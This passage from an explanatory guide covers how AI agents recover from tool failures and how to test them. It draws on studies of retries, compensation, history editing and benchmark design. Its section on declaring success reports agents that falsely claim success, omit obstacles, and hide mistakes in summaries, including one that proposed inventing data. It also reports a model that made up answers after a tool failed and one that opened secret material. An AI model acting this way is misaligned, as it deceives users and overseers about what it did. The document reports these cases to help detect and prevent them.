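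$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{action type}, \text{contents}, \text{time window}).$$

The same inputs always give the same key. But if the harness recalculates the key for each retry, a reworded passenger name or a new time window would change it, and the service would treat the retry as a new booking. It is safer to create the key once, save it before the first call and reuse it until the agent knows the result. If the user wants two identical tickets, each ticket needs its own key.

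Not every service accepts such keys, so the method also checks the outcome before retrying. After an unclear reply, the software waits and looks for the intended result. It stops if it finds the result, retries with the same key if the result is definitely missing, and waits again if the check is inconclusive. The check has to cover the whole result, since a booking record may exist without a paid ticket.

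In a simulator test of the method with Gemini Flash-Lite, one task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. When faults were frequent, an agent that simply retried produced duplicates in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for an agent that used the method. The share of successful runs rose from 64% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the keys from that of the checks.

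An idempotency key also doesn't stop an agent from acting on stale information. If the first call books the wrong flight, the key only prevents a retry from booking it again.

### Offsetting what the agent can't reverse

When a later step fails, the agent may need compensating actions, such as a refund or a correction, to offset earlier steps that have already taken effect. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them later, but holds back the email until everything else has succeeded. If a step fails, it discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order of dependency, so that it doesn't remove something another reservation still relies on.

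Holding the email back worked much better than compensating afterwards. In 500 test runs where the agent should not have sent an email, a system that relied on compensation sent 400 emails and Atomix sent none. Both delivered all 500 emails that should have been sent. But Atomix relies on someone classifying each tool correctly before the agent uses it. When the researchers wrongly labelled the email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails.

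For the London trip, the agent should reserve the refundable hotel first, buy the non-refundable ticket next and email the client last. If the ticket purchase fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, and the client never receives a wrong date. This order doesn't help when two irreversible steps depend on each other. If the agent has to buy non-refundable tickets from two airlines and the second purchase fails, no software on the agent's side can reverse the first.

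## Recovering from failures and reporting them

When a step fails, an agent can repeat it, look for another route to the same result, or stop and tell the user. The best choice depends on whether the failure is temporary, whether another route exists, and whether the failed step could have taken effect anyway.

### Retry, switch or stop

Suppose a flight search returns an error. Repeating the search takes 5 seconds and works 60% of the time, while searching through a travel site takes 60 seconds and works 80% of the time. If the agent retries first and switches only if that fails, it takes $5 + 0.4 \times 60 = 29$ seconds on average. If it switches first and retries only if that fails, it takes $60 + 0.2 \times 5 = 61$ seconds. With these invented numbers, the agent should retry first unless the retry's chance of working is below about 7%. Before retrying a payment, the agent still needs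 to use an idempotency key or check the booking record, so that it doesn't charge the user twice.

The type of error helps with these estimates. A "too many requests" error usually clears after a short wait, but a rejected password will fail however often the agent sends it. The agent should stop when no remaining route is likely to work, or when the only ones left need permission that the user hasn't given. *AgentCheck* (2026), a set of 120 fault scenarios, includes cases where a tool denies access. To pass these, the agent must report the refusal and not look for a way around it.

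### Tests with controlled failures

If a benchmark makes tools fail purely at random, an agent that retries everything can do well by luck, and a sensible agent can fail because the fault happened to persist. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting in advance what kind of recovery, if any, is possible in each episode. In some episodes, the original tool still works between random failures, so retrying can succeed. In others, one route stays blocked throughout, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool. In the rest, every route stays blocked, and the agent should stop and escalate.

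The software sits between the agent and tools from existing benchmarks and can produce nine types of failure. Six come with an error: a timeout, a rate limit, a server error, a garbled response, rejected credentials or a changed interface. The other three are silent failures, in which the response looks normal but has empty fields, out-of-date values or numbers that are wrong by 10% to 25%.

The team tested seven models on ten groups of tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks the models passed with and without failures for three of those groups.

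| Model | Retail service | Telecom service | Multi-turn tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1 → 15.8 | 21.1 → 19.3 | 31.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 → 17.5 | 25.4 → 21.1 | 26.0 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0 → 21.1 | 21.1 → 16.7 | 39.5 → 19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.9 → 42.1 | 36.8 → 25.4 | 59.5 → 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0 → 37.7 | 38.6 → 29.8 | 50.0 → 29.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5 → 29.8 | 89.5 → 68.4 | 77.5 → 38.5 |
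| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9 → 56.1 | 91.2 → 71.1 | 81.5 → 54.5 |

Performance fell in 69 of the 70 comparisons, and the one exception, a gain of three tasks out of 50, is within the noise. The largest drop was 46.7 points, for Qwen3-4B on another set of retail tasks. Models that scored high with working tools could still drop sharply, as GLM-4.7 did when it lost about half of its successes on multi-turn tool calls. None of the seven models is among the strongest current ones, so the table shows that the weakness is common but not how much it affects today's best agents.

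The size of these drops also depends on how often the tools fail. Chen and colleagues gave every call on an unblocked route a 40% chance of failing, with at most five random failures per episode and at most two in a row on the same tool. They describe this as a severe stress test, and the 40% rate is not an estimate of how often real tools fail. Qwen3-4B passed about 64% of one set of retail tasks with no failures, 53.2% when 5% of calls failed and 21.6% when 40% did.

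Retrying is also safer after the simulated errors than after real ones. A call that returned an error never took effect, so repeating it could not buy anything twice.

### A memory of which errors are recoverable

To help agents choose, the team built a memory that records how often an episode still succeeded after a given tool returned a given error. For each pair of tool and error it stores two counts, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures. Together these define a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain probability and has the mean

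$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

Suppose the counts for timeouts in the flight search are $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 4$, which gives an estimated recovery rate of 67%. In the next episode, the search times out and the agent never completes the booking. The memory adds 1 to $\beta$, and the estimate falls to $8/13$, or about 62%. If the agent had recovered, $\alpha$ would have risen to 9 and the estimate to 69%.

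The more evidence the memory holds, the less each new result changes its estimate. A single failure lowers the estimate from 50% to 33% when the starting counts are 1 success and 1 failure. With 80 successes and 40 failures, it takes 40 more failures in a row to lower the estimate to 50%. A long record therefore makes the memory slow to react when a tool becomes unreliable without notice.

The harness puts these estimates in the prompt, along with a list of alternative tools and a few rules. Under these rules, the agent must retry at least once, check that an alternative tool returned every field it needs, confirm all details before an irreversible action, and hand over to a person only after trying the other options.

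The team also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks, with the memory in its prompt. The table gives pass rates in percent on 402 other retail tasks. The last column is for a version with five extra tools that look up the same data in different ways.

| System | No failures | Failures | Failures, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| With the memory | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
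| Trained, memory removed for the test | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Trained, with the memory | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

The memory helped more than the training did, and together they recovered nearly half of the performance lost to the failures. The extra tools also helped the original model a lot, which is good evidence for giving agents alternatives to switch to. Recovery used more computation, about 117,000 tokens per task for the combined system compared with 70,000 for the original model. With Qwen3-8B, which coped better to begin with, the memory raised the pass rate only from 33.3% to 39.3%.

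Most of the memory's benefit may come from its simplest parts, the rules and the list of alternatives. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, they raised the pass rate from 23.2% to 33.7% without any recorded recovery rates. The recorded rates alone raised it to only 24.9%. Updating the counts after each episode added several more points, but those updates relied on the benchmark's check of whether the task had succeeded. A deployed agent often has no such check, and if it wrongly believes that it booked a flight, it will record a failure as a success.

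The estimates are also easy to misread because they measure how often the whole episode succeeded, whatever the agent did after the error. If an agent usually recovers from timeouts by switching tools, its recorded recovery rate will be high even if retrying rarely works. But the prompt includes an instruction to treat a high rate as a reason to retry.

These results provide little evidence about whether a model stops when it should. Episodes with no working route appeared only in training, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for correctly giving up on a task. Training didn't reward it either, since a model could then learn to give up on tasks it could have finished. During training, the share of episodes in which the model escalated rose from 23.7% to 33.3%, but nobody measured how many of those decisions were right.

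### Failures with no error message

The memory worked best when the tool returned an explicit error, because an agent can't look up the right response to an error it hasn't noticed. The memory raised pass rates by 18 to 25 points in episodes with timeouts, rate limits, server errors or garbled responses, but lowered the pass rate from 33.8% to 29.2% in episodes with plausible wrong values.

Whether an agent notices a wrong value depends partly on what it reads next. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may contradict the value in time, contradict it only after the agent has acted on it, or never contradict it. If a search reports the 07:30 fare as £104 instead of £140, the agent may see the correct fare on the payment page before it buys the ticket, or only on a card statement afterwards. In the experiments for *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, only the first affected call returned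 a corrupted value, so an agent could have caught the fault by reading the value again. If a tool makes the same error every time, the agent needs a second source.

Real tools also leave out information when no fault has occurred. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 biology databases that agents reach through a collection called ToolUniverse. They looked for calls that appeared to succeed but returned results that weren't good enough for the task, without the agent or the user learning of the limitation. For example, a database might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as if they were all the records.

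Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers, the code that turns those interfaces into tools for an agent. The most common problem was missing data. For example, one database's website shows how likely a peptide is to kill microbes, but its programming interface omits that figure. The agent also misread some complete results. In one case, it mistook a score on a logarithmic scale for a general confidence rating. The agent usually told the user about explicit errors but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete.

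The team wrote its tests around problems it already suspected, so the 91 failures don't mean that 46% of calls go wrong. They still show why agents should be careful with empty or short results. If a flight search returns 20 flights, none after 18:40, the agent should check for a second page before telling the user that there are no later flights. Similarly, *AgentCheck* says the agent must treat an empty response as missing data, not as a negative answer.

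Silent failures can also remain after an attempted repair. Suppose the flight search switches from local time to UTC, and a developer or the agent rewrites the code that reads its results. A test with a July flight would expose an error in the new code, but a test with a January flight will pass even if the code ignores the switch, because local time in Britain is the same as UTC in winter.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a test matters, using documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite. Checks on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the change's release note reduced this to 6.5%. These repairs were combinations of prepared code fragments. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input still helped, but much less with the strongest model, GPT-5.6-luna. It cut the share of that model's wrong programs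 that passed the checks from 71% to 48%, though the model wrote few wrong programs.

### Clearer errors and help from a second model

An explicit error is more useful if it identifies what to fix, but in one experiment this detail did not reduce invalid calls. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared three ways of presenting the same tools: a prose description, a formal schema that lists the permitted fields and values, and the schema plus error messages that name the faulty field. Runs averaged 5.39 invalid calls with prose and 3.72 with either version of the schema. Valid but useless calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03, and no run completed its task.

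This was a pilot with one very small model (0.5 billion parameters), which probably couldn't have solved the tasks whatever error message it got. Larger models did benefit from specific error messages in tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. A good error message can help an agent correct a malformed call, but it won't give the agent a better plan.

Sometimes the conversation goes wrong because the user asks for something ambiguous or something the service doesn't offer. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) built 588 such situations from airline and retail tasks. In each one, the user had already made the faulty request when the agent took over the conversation. The agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had to file an internal report about an ambiguous request and then complete the task. If the service couldn't do what the user wanted, they had to hand the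 user over to a person.

Without help, the agents almost never succeeded with ambiguous requests and succeeded with about 20% of unsupported ones. The first figure is low partly because the scoring required the internal report, which the agents' instructions didn't mention. The researchers' method, ReIn, uses a second model to check the conversation for known types of error and, if it finds one, write a recovery plan. The harness then inserts the plan into the agent's reasoning before its next reply. ReIn raised the success rate with every pair of models the researchers tried. In a comparison using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it worked better than adding the same advice to the agent's standing instructions.

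The plan needed an accompanying tool. When it only asked the agent to begin its reply with an apology, without providing a tool for it, the agent ignored the plan every time. For a flight agent, a "hand over to staff" tool may therefore work better than a sentence recommending a handover.

### Why a clean history can mislead

After a failure, the agent's context contains a record of its mistakes. Removing this record may help, because models tend to do worse when they can see their own earlier errors. Harnesses also rewrite the history when they shorten it or pass the work to another agent. However, editing the history doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as buying a ticket for the wrong Friday.

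In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this with tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from that point with the same grid but one of four versions of the history. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that were correct at the end.

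| History given to the next model | Entries correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50.1 |
| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6 |
| Original, plus a note naming the mistake and the correct value | 65.8 |
| Rewritten to show the agent entering the correct value | 43.7 |

The last two versions both contained the correct value, but one helped and the other did harm. A model has little reason to return to an entry after reading that it is finished. This can explain only part of the loss, because most of it was on other entries, and the researchers don't know why.

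The truthful note helped mostly at the entry it named. A deployed harness may detect an error without having the correct answer, and in a separate test, a note that only pointed out the wrong value had no clear effect.

In a second experiment, they froze 65 tasks in everyday apps just after a database write. They independently varied whether the history reported the write as a success or a failure and whether the change was actually in the database. The table shows how often the next model completed the whole task, in percent.

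| The history reports | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 45.4 | 38.5 |
| Success | 28.5 | 48.9 |

A true report was better in both columns. A false report of success did the most harm, because the next model often didn't repeat the missing step. A false report of failure led to duplicates. In tasks where the write had added a new record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success. For an airline booking, the duplicate would be a second ticket. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a confirmation, so part of the difference may come from the wording.

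Neither experiment deleted a mistake outright, but deletion would also remove the record that something needs correcting, so the same risk probably applies. If the harness can restore the environment to its state before the error, the history is still accurate after the mistake is deleted, and this objection no longer applies. If it can't, it should keep the failed step and add the current state: "Booked for 12 June by mistake. The user wants 19 June. The first ticket is still active."

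### Declaring success after failing

The same danger arises when the agent makes the false report. In the runs that supplied the frozen grids, agents declared the task done 1,074 times, and 393 of those times (37%) the grid contained a wrong value that the tool had accepted.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, searched 9,876 customer-service runs for false successes, where an agent claims success in a run that failed. When only the agent could change the environment, it claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failed runs. In telecom tasks, where the user could also make changes, it did so in only 3%, perhaps because customers tell the agent when their phone still doesn't work. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they made an explicit claim about the outcome.

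Other language models didn't do well at detecting when a customer service agent falsely reported success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of five models scored only 0.65, partly because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple program that weighs which words appear in the run scored 0.83. Such a program needs examples from the same kind of work, so Advani recommends it for choosing which runs to inspect. For a booking, the harness can do better by looking for the ticket in the airline's records.

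Omitting a problem is a milder form of the same fault. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often didn't report obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who use the models in another harness can't assume it has similar instructions.

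OpenAI had already shelved an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. One reason, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, was that the model inaccurately reported what it had and hadn't done.

False reports can also pass from one stage of a task to the next. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol included instructions to hide mistakes in the summaries it wrote so that it could continue its work later. In one, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. OpenAI detected such behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during that model's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. A harness that relies on these summaries should keep the original tool results, so that a later agent or a person can check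 the summaries against them.

### What a failure report should contain

A user reading a failure report needs to know what state things are in and what to do next. A useful report covers:

- whether the agent reached the goal, failed to reach it or can't tell, in the first sentence;
- what has already taken effect, including money spent and messages sent;
- which step failed and what the tool returned, without a guess in place of the missing result;
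- what the agent tried afterwards, and what it deliberately didn't try;
- any result that may be incomplete or out of date;
- what the user has to decide or do, and by when.

Suppose the call to book the 07:30 has timed out and the airline's bookings page has stopped working. The agent might write: "I can't confirm your 07:30 flight to London. The booking request timed out at 10:05, so the airline may have charged you £140. Its bookings page has failed three times since then. I haven't tried to book again, because you could end up with two tickets. Your hotel is reserved, and you can cancel it for free until 6 pm. Could you call the airline to ask whether a ticket exists? If it doesn't, would you like me to try the 07:30 again or book the 18:40?"

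## Testing an agent under uncertainty

A useful test has to rule out the possibility that an agent recovered from a single timed-out booking by luck, or that it failed because it is bad at booking flights even when nothing goes wrong.

### Building the test

The designer starts with a task the agent can do when it has all the information, then adds one disturbance at a time:

| Version | What changes | Correct result |
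|---|---|---|
| Full information | Nothing: the user names the 07:30 to London | One ticket for the 07:30 |
| Missing hour | The user says only "the Friday flight" but can answer questions | The same |
| Lost reply | The booking succeeds but the call times out | The same |
| Sold seat | The 07:30 sells out after the search | No ticket, and a message offering the 18:40 |
| Control | Extra messages or delays, but no new information | One ticket for the 07:30 |

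The designer should keep the scoring the same wherever possible, so that a lower score is due to the disturbance and not to a stricter checker. When a disturbance makes the original result impossible, as the sold seat does, the designer should write down the new correct result before running any agent.

A fact removed from a request may still appear elsewhere in the environment. In a flight test, for example, a booking tool with "07:30" in its example call would reveal the missing time. For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues compared the request, tool descriptions, tool results and error messages of each incomplete version with those of the full one. They also kept their notes on the changes outside the agent's workspace.

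Keeping only the tasks an agent passed in a single run can overstate how reliably it passes them. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and the designer keeps the 50 or so that it passes in one run. On the next run it will pass only about 25 of those, even if the designer has withheld or changed nothing. The designer therefore needs new runs with full information to measure the agent's baseline pass rate on the tasks that were kept.

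A control like the one in IntentFlux rules out simpler explanations, such as a longer conversation. Testing a remedy requires a control too. If a new harness makes two extra model calls before each booking, the fair comparison is the old harness with two extra calls to recheck its work.

After measuring the effect of each disturbance separately, the designer can combine them. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time with full information, 80% when the hour is missing and 75% when the seat is sold. If the losses add up, success with both disturbances should be 65%. A result of 50% would mean that the two make each other worse, perhaps because the seat sells while the agent waits for an answer. Testing every combination of three disturbances requires eight versions of each task.

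### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds once in three tries on every task has the same average success rate as one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. The first agent is useful for writing code if a program can pick out the attempt that works. The second is safer for booking flights, because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

Two measures separate these cases. Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass$^k$ is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds in $s$ of $n$ runs on a task, the estimates are

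$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

For example, an agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a pass@3 of 100%, because any three of those runs include a success. Its pass$^3$ is 40%, because four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes.

Huang and colleagues report these results for each harness over AM-Bench's three runs, in percent, averaged over the five models and six kinds of incomplete instructions:

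| Harness | Average success | At least once | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 22.2 | 36.1 | 9.7 |
| OpenClaw | 20.7 | 32.4 | 10.0 |
| NullClaw | 19.9 | 28.1 | 12.1 |
| NanoBot | 16.2 | 26.0 | 7.6 |

Codex has the higher average success rate, but NullClaw more often succeeds in all three runs of a task. The average alone doesn't determine either measure of success over repeated runs. If Codex had a 22.2% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row only about 1% of the time. The actual figure is higher because its successes are concentrated on certain tasks.

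Incomplete instructions also made success less repeatable. With full information, agents succeeded at least once in 85.0% of cases and every time in 67.0%. With the goal missing, the figures were 23.8% and 3.4%.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) found a similar spread in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks in everyday and professional software. Of 2,286 model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded in all three runs, 65.0% failed in all three and 22.5% had mixed results. The success rate is therefore 12.5% if all three runs must succeed, 35% if one success is enough and 24% if the runs are averaged.

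### How many tasks a comparison needs

If an agent's true success rate is $p$ and it attempts $n$ independent tasks once each, the standard error of its measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If an agent succeeds on 50 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

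Adding new tasks improves the estimate of an agent's success rate more than repeating existing ones. If an agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the others, repeating them gives no new information about how it would do on different tasks. If it has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, running each one three times instead of once reduces the standard error from 5 points to 2.9. Real agents fall between these extremes, so running 48 tasks three times each gives a less precise estimate than running 144 different tasks once.

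Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise than comparing them on separate sets, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. If agent A passes 55 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 45 of a different 100, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily be due to chance. If they get the same scores on a shared set of 100 tasks, with 14 passed only by A and 4 only by B, the standard error falls to about 4 points and the gap is probably real.

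A paired comparison also shows how consistently an advantage holds across tasks. In AM-Bench, Codex led OpenClaw by 1.5 points, but it did better on 24 tasks, worse on 19 and tied on 5, so the lead gives little reason to prefer Codex for a new task.

Lee instead paired successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The tools used in the successful runs overlapped more with those used in successful runs from other model families, by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap was not detectable in the first half of a run. Lee concludes that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure, but pairing controls only for the model and the task. Misreading a file, for example, could cause an agent both to call unusual tools and to fail.

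Lee estimates that if the third of runs with the least typical tools were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 points. After a restart, an agent that books flights would first have to find out what it had already booked.

### A game that combines several kinds of uncertainty

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five models in a grid game with several disturbances at once. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 squares around it. The game includes:

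- **Hidden rules:** touching a special tile may produce a key, a hazard or nothing. The result depends partly on the agent's remaining energy, which the instructions don't explain.
- **Paid information:** the agent can spend energy to see further for one step or to reveal hidden squares.
- **Noise:** up to 20% of the squares may appear wrongly, and up to 10% of moves may fail.
- **A changing world:** hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps and the agent jumps to another square every 50.
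- **A changing agent:** at step 100, the agent's moves become less reliable and information becomes more expensive.

Each model played 50 games on each size of grid. The table shows the percentage it won.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

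The models' ranking changes with the size of the grid, and it also changed when Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one disturbance at a time. They attribute this to the models' different strategies. GPT-5 mini paid for a lot of information early and then followed a plan, so sudden jumps to another square disrupted it. GPT-5.2 explored more by moving, and it won nearly every game when the jumps came every 10 steps, perhaps because each jump showed it a new part of the grid for free. GPT-5 mini did badly when only a few squares were hidden. When many were hidden, it did much better and paid to reveal them more often. Qwen3 spent most of its energy early by touching tiles to see what happened.

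These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. With 50 games, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for scores near 50%, so the top three models on the smallest grid are statistically tied. The tests of single disturbances used only five games per setting, which gives a standard error of about 22 points. Some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance.

The game also provides little evidence about changes in the agent itself. The four stronger models won in 23 to 85 steps on average, so many of their winning games ended before step 100. The tests of single disturbances covered noise, hidden squares, spreading hazards and jumps, but not changes in the agent.

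### Faults taken from real systems

A test designer who invents faults may choose ones that rarely happen. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) links each of its 22 fault types to a problem developers reported on GitHub or to a published study. In one report, a typo in a user's request carried over into a tool name, no tool had that name, and the software crashed. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, and the agent software froze.

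They applied these faults to 199 short tasks and tested 21 models, mostly open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the faults by the part of the POMDP they affect:

| Part affected | Example | Typical drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos, reworded tool descriptions | Under 5 |
| Action | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 |
| Reward | A wrong tool with "Fast" or "Budget" in its name | About 40 |
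| Transition | A timeout, rejected credentials or a garbled reply | About 30 |

Larger models were more accurate when there were no faults, but they were not reliably more robust to faults. LoopTool's 32-billion-parameter model lost 39.6 points when calls failed, while its 8-billion-parameter version lost 29.6. The closed model o4-mini lost 27.6. None of these is a current frontier model.

Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with 16 of the fault types, none of which involved failed calls. When calls failed, this model lost 23.1 points, while a model trained the same way on tasks without faults lost 31.5. The two models were about equally accurate when there were no faults.

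The improvement seems to come from persistence. The model trained on clean tasks often made no further call after one failed. The new model gave up less often, and failures in these cases fell from 808 to 702. But it also made more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428, so persistence is risky with payments even though it is useful in a flight search.

### Agents trained on fixed tools

Training on a fixed set of tools can produce high scores that depend on those tools staying the same. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to look up places in Beijing with 12 tools. On new questions with the same tools, the version trained on recorded examples scored 82% and the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 91%.

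The researchers then reversed the order in which the tools depended on each other. For example, during training the agent used a place's name to find its coordinates and the coordinates to find a phone number. After the reversal, it had to get the phone number from the name first. The tool descriptions explained this, but accuracy fell to 40% and 44%. The untrained model scored 20%, so training still helped overall. But at three earlier stages, the version trained on examples scored only 13% to 17%.

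The two versions differed more when a tool's reply directed the agent to a replacement. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 89% to 90%, depending on the tool, and the other scored 49% to 65%. The lower-scoring version often continued as if the original call had worked.

Both versions did badly when a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed. The version trained on examples refused to answer in only 0.2% of these cases. The other version often acknowledged the failure but made up an answer anyway, perhaps because its training had rewarded answers but never refusals.

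Adding disturbances to 30% of the recorded examples raised the refusal rate to 99.6%. Nearly all of this gain came from examples in which a tool failed permanently and the correct response was to stop. Training on only the other kinds of disturbance left the rate at about 2%. In AgentRobustBench, persistence carried over to unfamiliar faults, but in this experiment the model learned to stop only from examples of stopping. The tests also closely resembled those examples, so the refusal rate may be lower for other kinds of dead end.

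### How a test can mislead

Simulated users usually answer immediately and correctly, which can make an agent seem to perform better than it would with real people. A more realistic simulator would sometimes reply late, answer only half the question, or say "I don't know". Designers can use real conversations to set how often each of these happens.

Tests can also exaggerate how often tools fail, as BENCH2ROBUST does. AgentRobustBench makes the first call fail in every run of its failed-call tests. High failure rates make a weakness easier to measure, but they don't predict how much it will matter in real use. For example, if 1% of real calls have a fault, a task with 20 calls has an 18% chance of at least one. If the fault lowers success by 30 points when it occurs, the overall loss is about 5.5 points. A link to a real bug report shows that a fault can happen, but only logs show how often.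 A rare fault should still have its own test if it could make the agent buy a second ticket.

A lucky guess can look like good judgement in a test. If the right answer to "the Friday flight" is always the 07:30, the earliest departure, an agent that always books the earliest flight will pass without asking which one the user meant. The test designer can pair two tasks that have the same request but different right answers, and give credit only if the agent gets both right. An agent that always books the earliest flight will then fail every pair.

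Many tests, including AM-Bench, also give no credit for correct stopping. In AgentRobustBench, an agent earns credit after rejected credentials only if it makes the correct call again, although a real agent should often report the problem instead. Scoring stops separately can reverse a ranking. Using the earlier values of 10 for the right ticket, −20 for a wrong one and 0 for no booking, compare two agents on 100 tasks:

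| Agent | Right | Wrong | Stopped | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 5 |

Agent A has the higher success rate, but agent B is more useful. The test should include both tasks that the agent can finish and tasks where it should stop. If it includes only the second kind, an agent that always stops will score well.

A checker that reads only the final output can miss what the agent did to produce it. In one AM-Bench task, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced identical reports in all 12 runs examined, but it had opened secret material in some of those runs. A checker can also be too strict about the steps an agent takes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one run of the same task because it skipped a required step, even though its submission passed the output checks.

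### What to log after release

Real use will include situations that no designer thought of. Four kinds of record are especially useful:

| Record | What it can reveal | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with the replies and what the agent did next | Questions that come too late, or that the agent could have answered by looking | Fewer questions may mean better guesses or more unspoken assumptions |
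| Corrections by users | Wrong assumptions, or old requirements still in use | Some users are changing their minds, and others fix the mistake themselves |
| Reversals, such as refunds and cancellations | Actions taken too early or on stale information | Plans change for other reasons, and mistakes that nobody can undo don't appear |
| Unreported failures | False claims of success and silent faults in tools | They appear only if someone checks |

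To find unreported failures, the developer can check a random sample of runs against outside records, including runs that the agent reported as successful. If a sample of 300 runs contains no false claims, the true rate is probably below 1%. The developer can also inspect runs that look suspicious or involve a lot of money, but should estimate the overall rate only from the random sample.

Each record should include the total number of tasks and the versions of the model, harness and tools. Ten refunds in a week may be a bad sign if the agent made 100 bookings, but a good one if it made 10,000. If refunds rise just after the airline changes its booking tool, the developer can rerun the original tests with the old and new versions to check whether the change caused the increase.

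Developers can turn failures found in the logs into new tests. If an agent bought a duplicate ticket because the reply to its first booking request was lost, the developer can recreate the lost reply and check that the agent now looks for an existing booking before it tries again. Developers should keep some of these tests out of training and prompt design, because an agent can learn to pass a familiar test without getting better at similar tasks.
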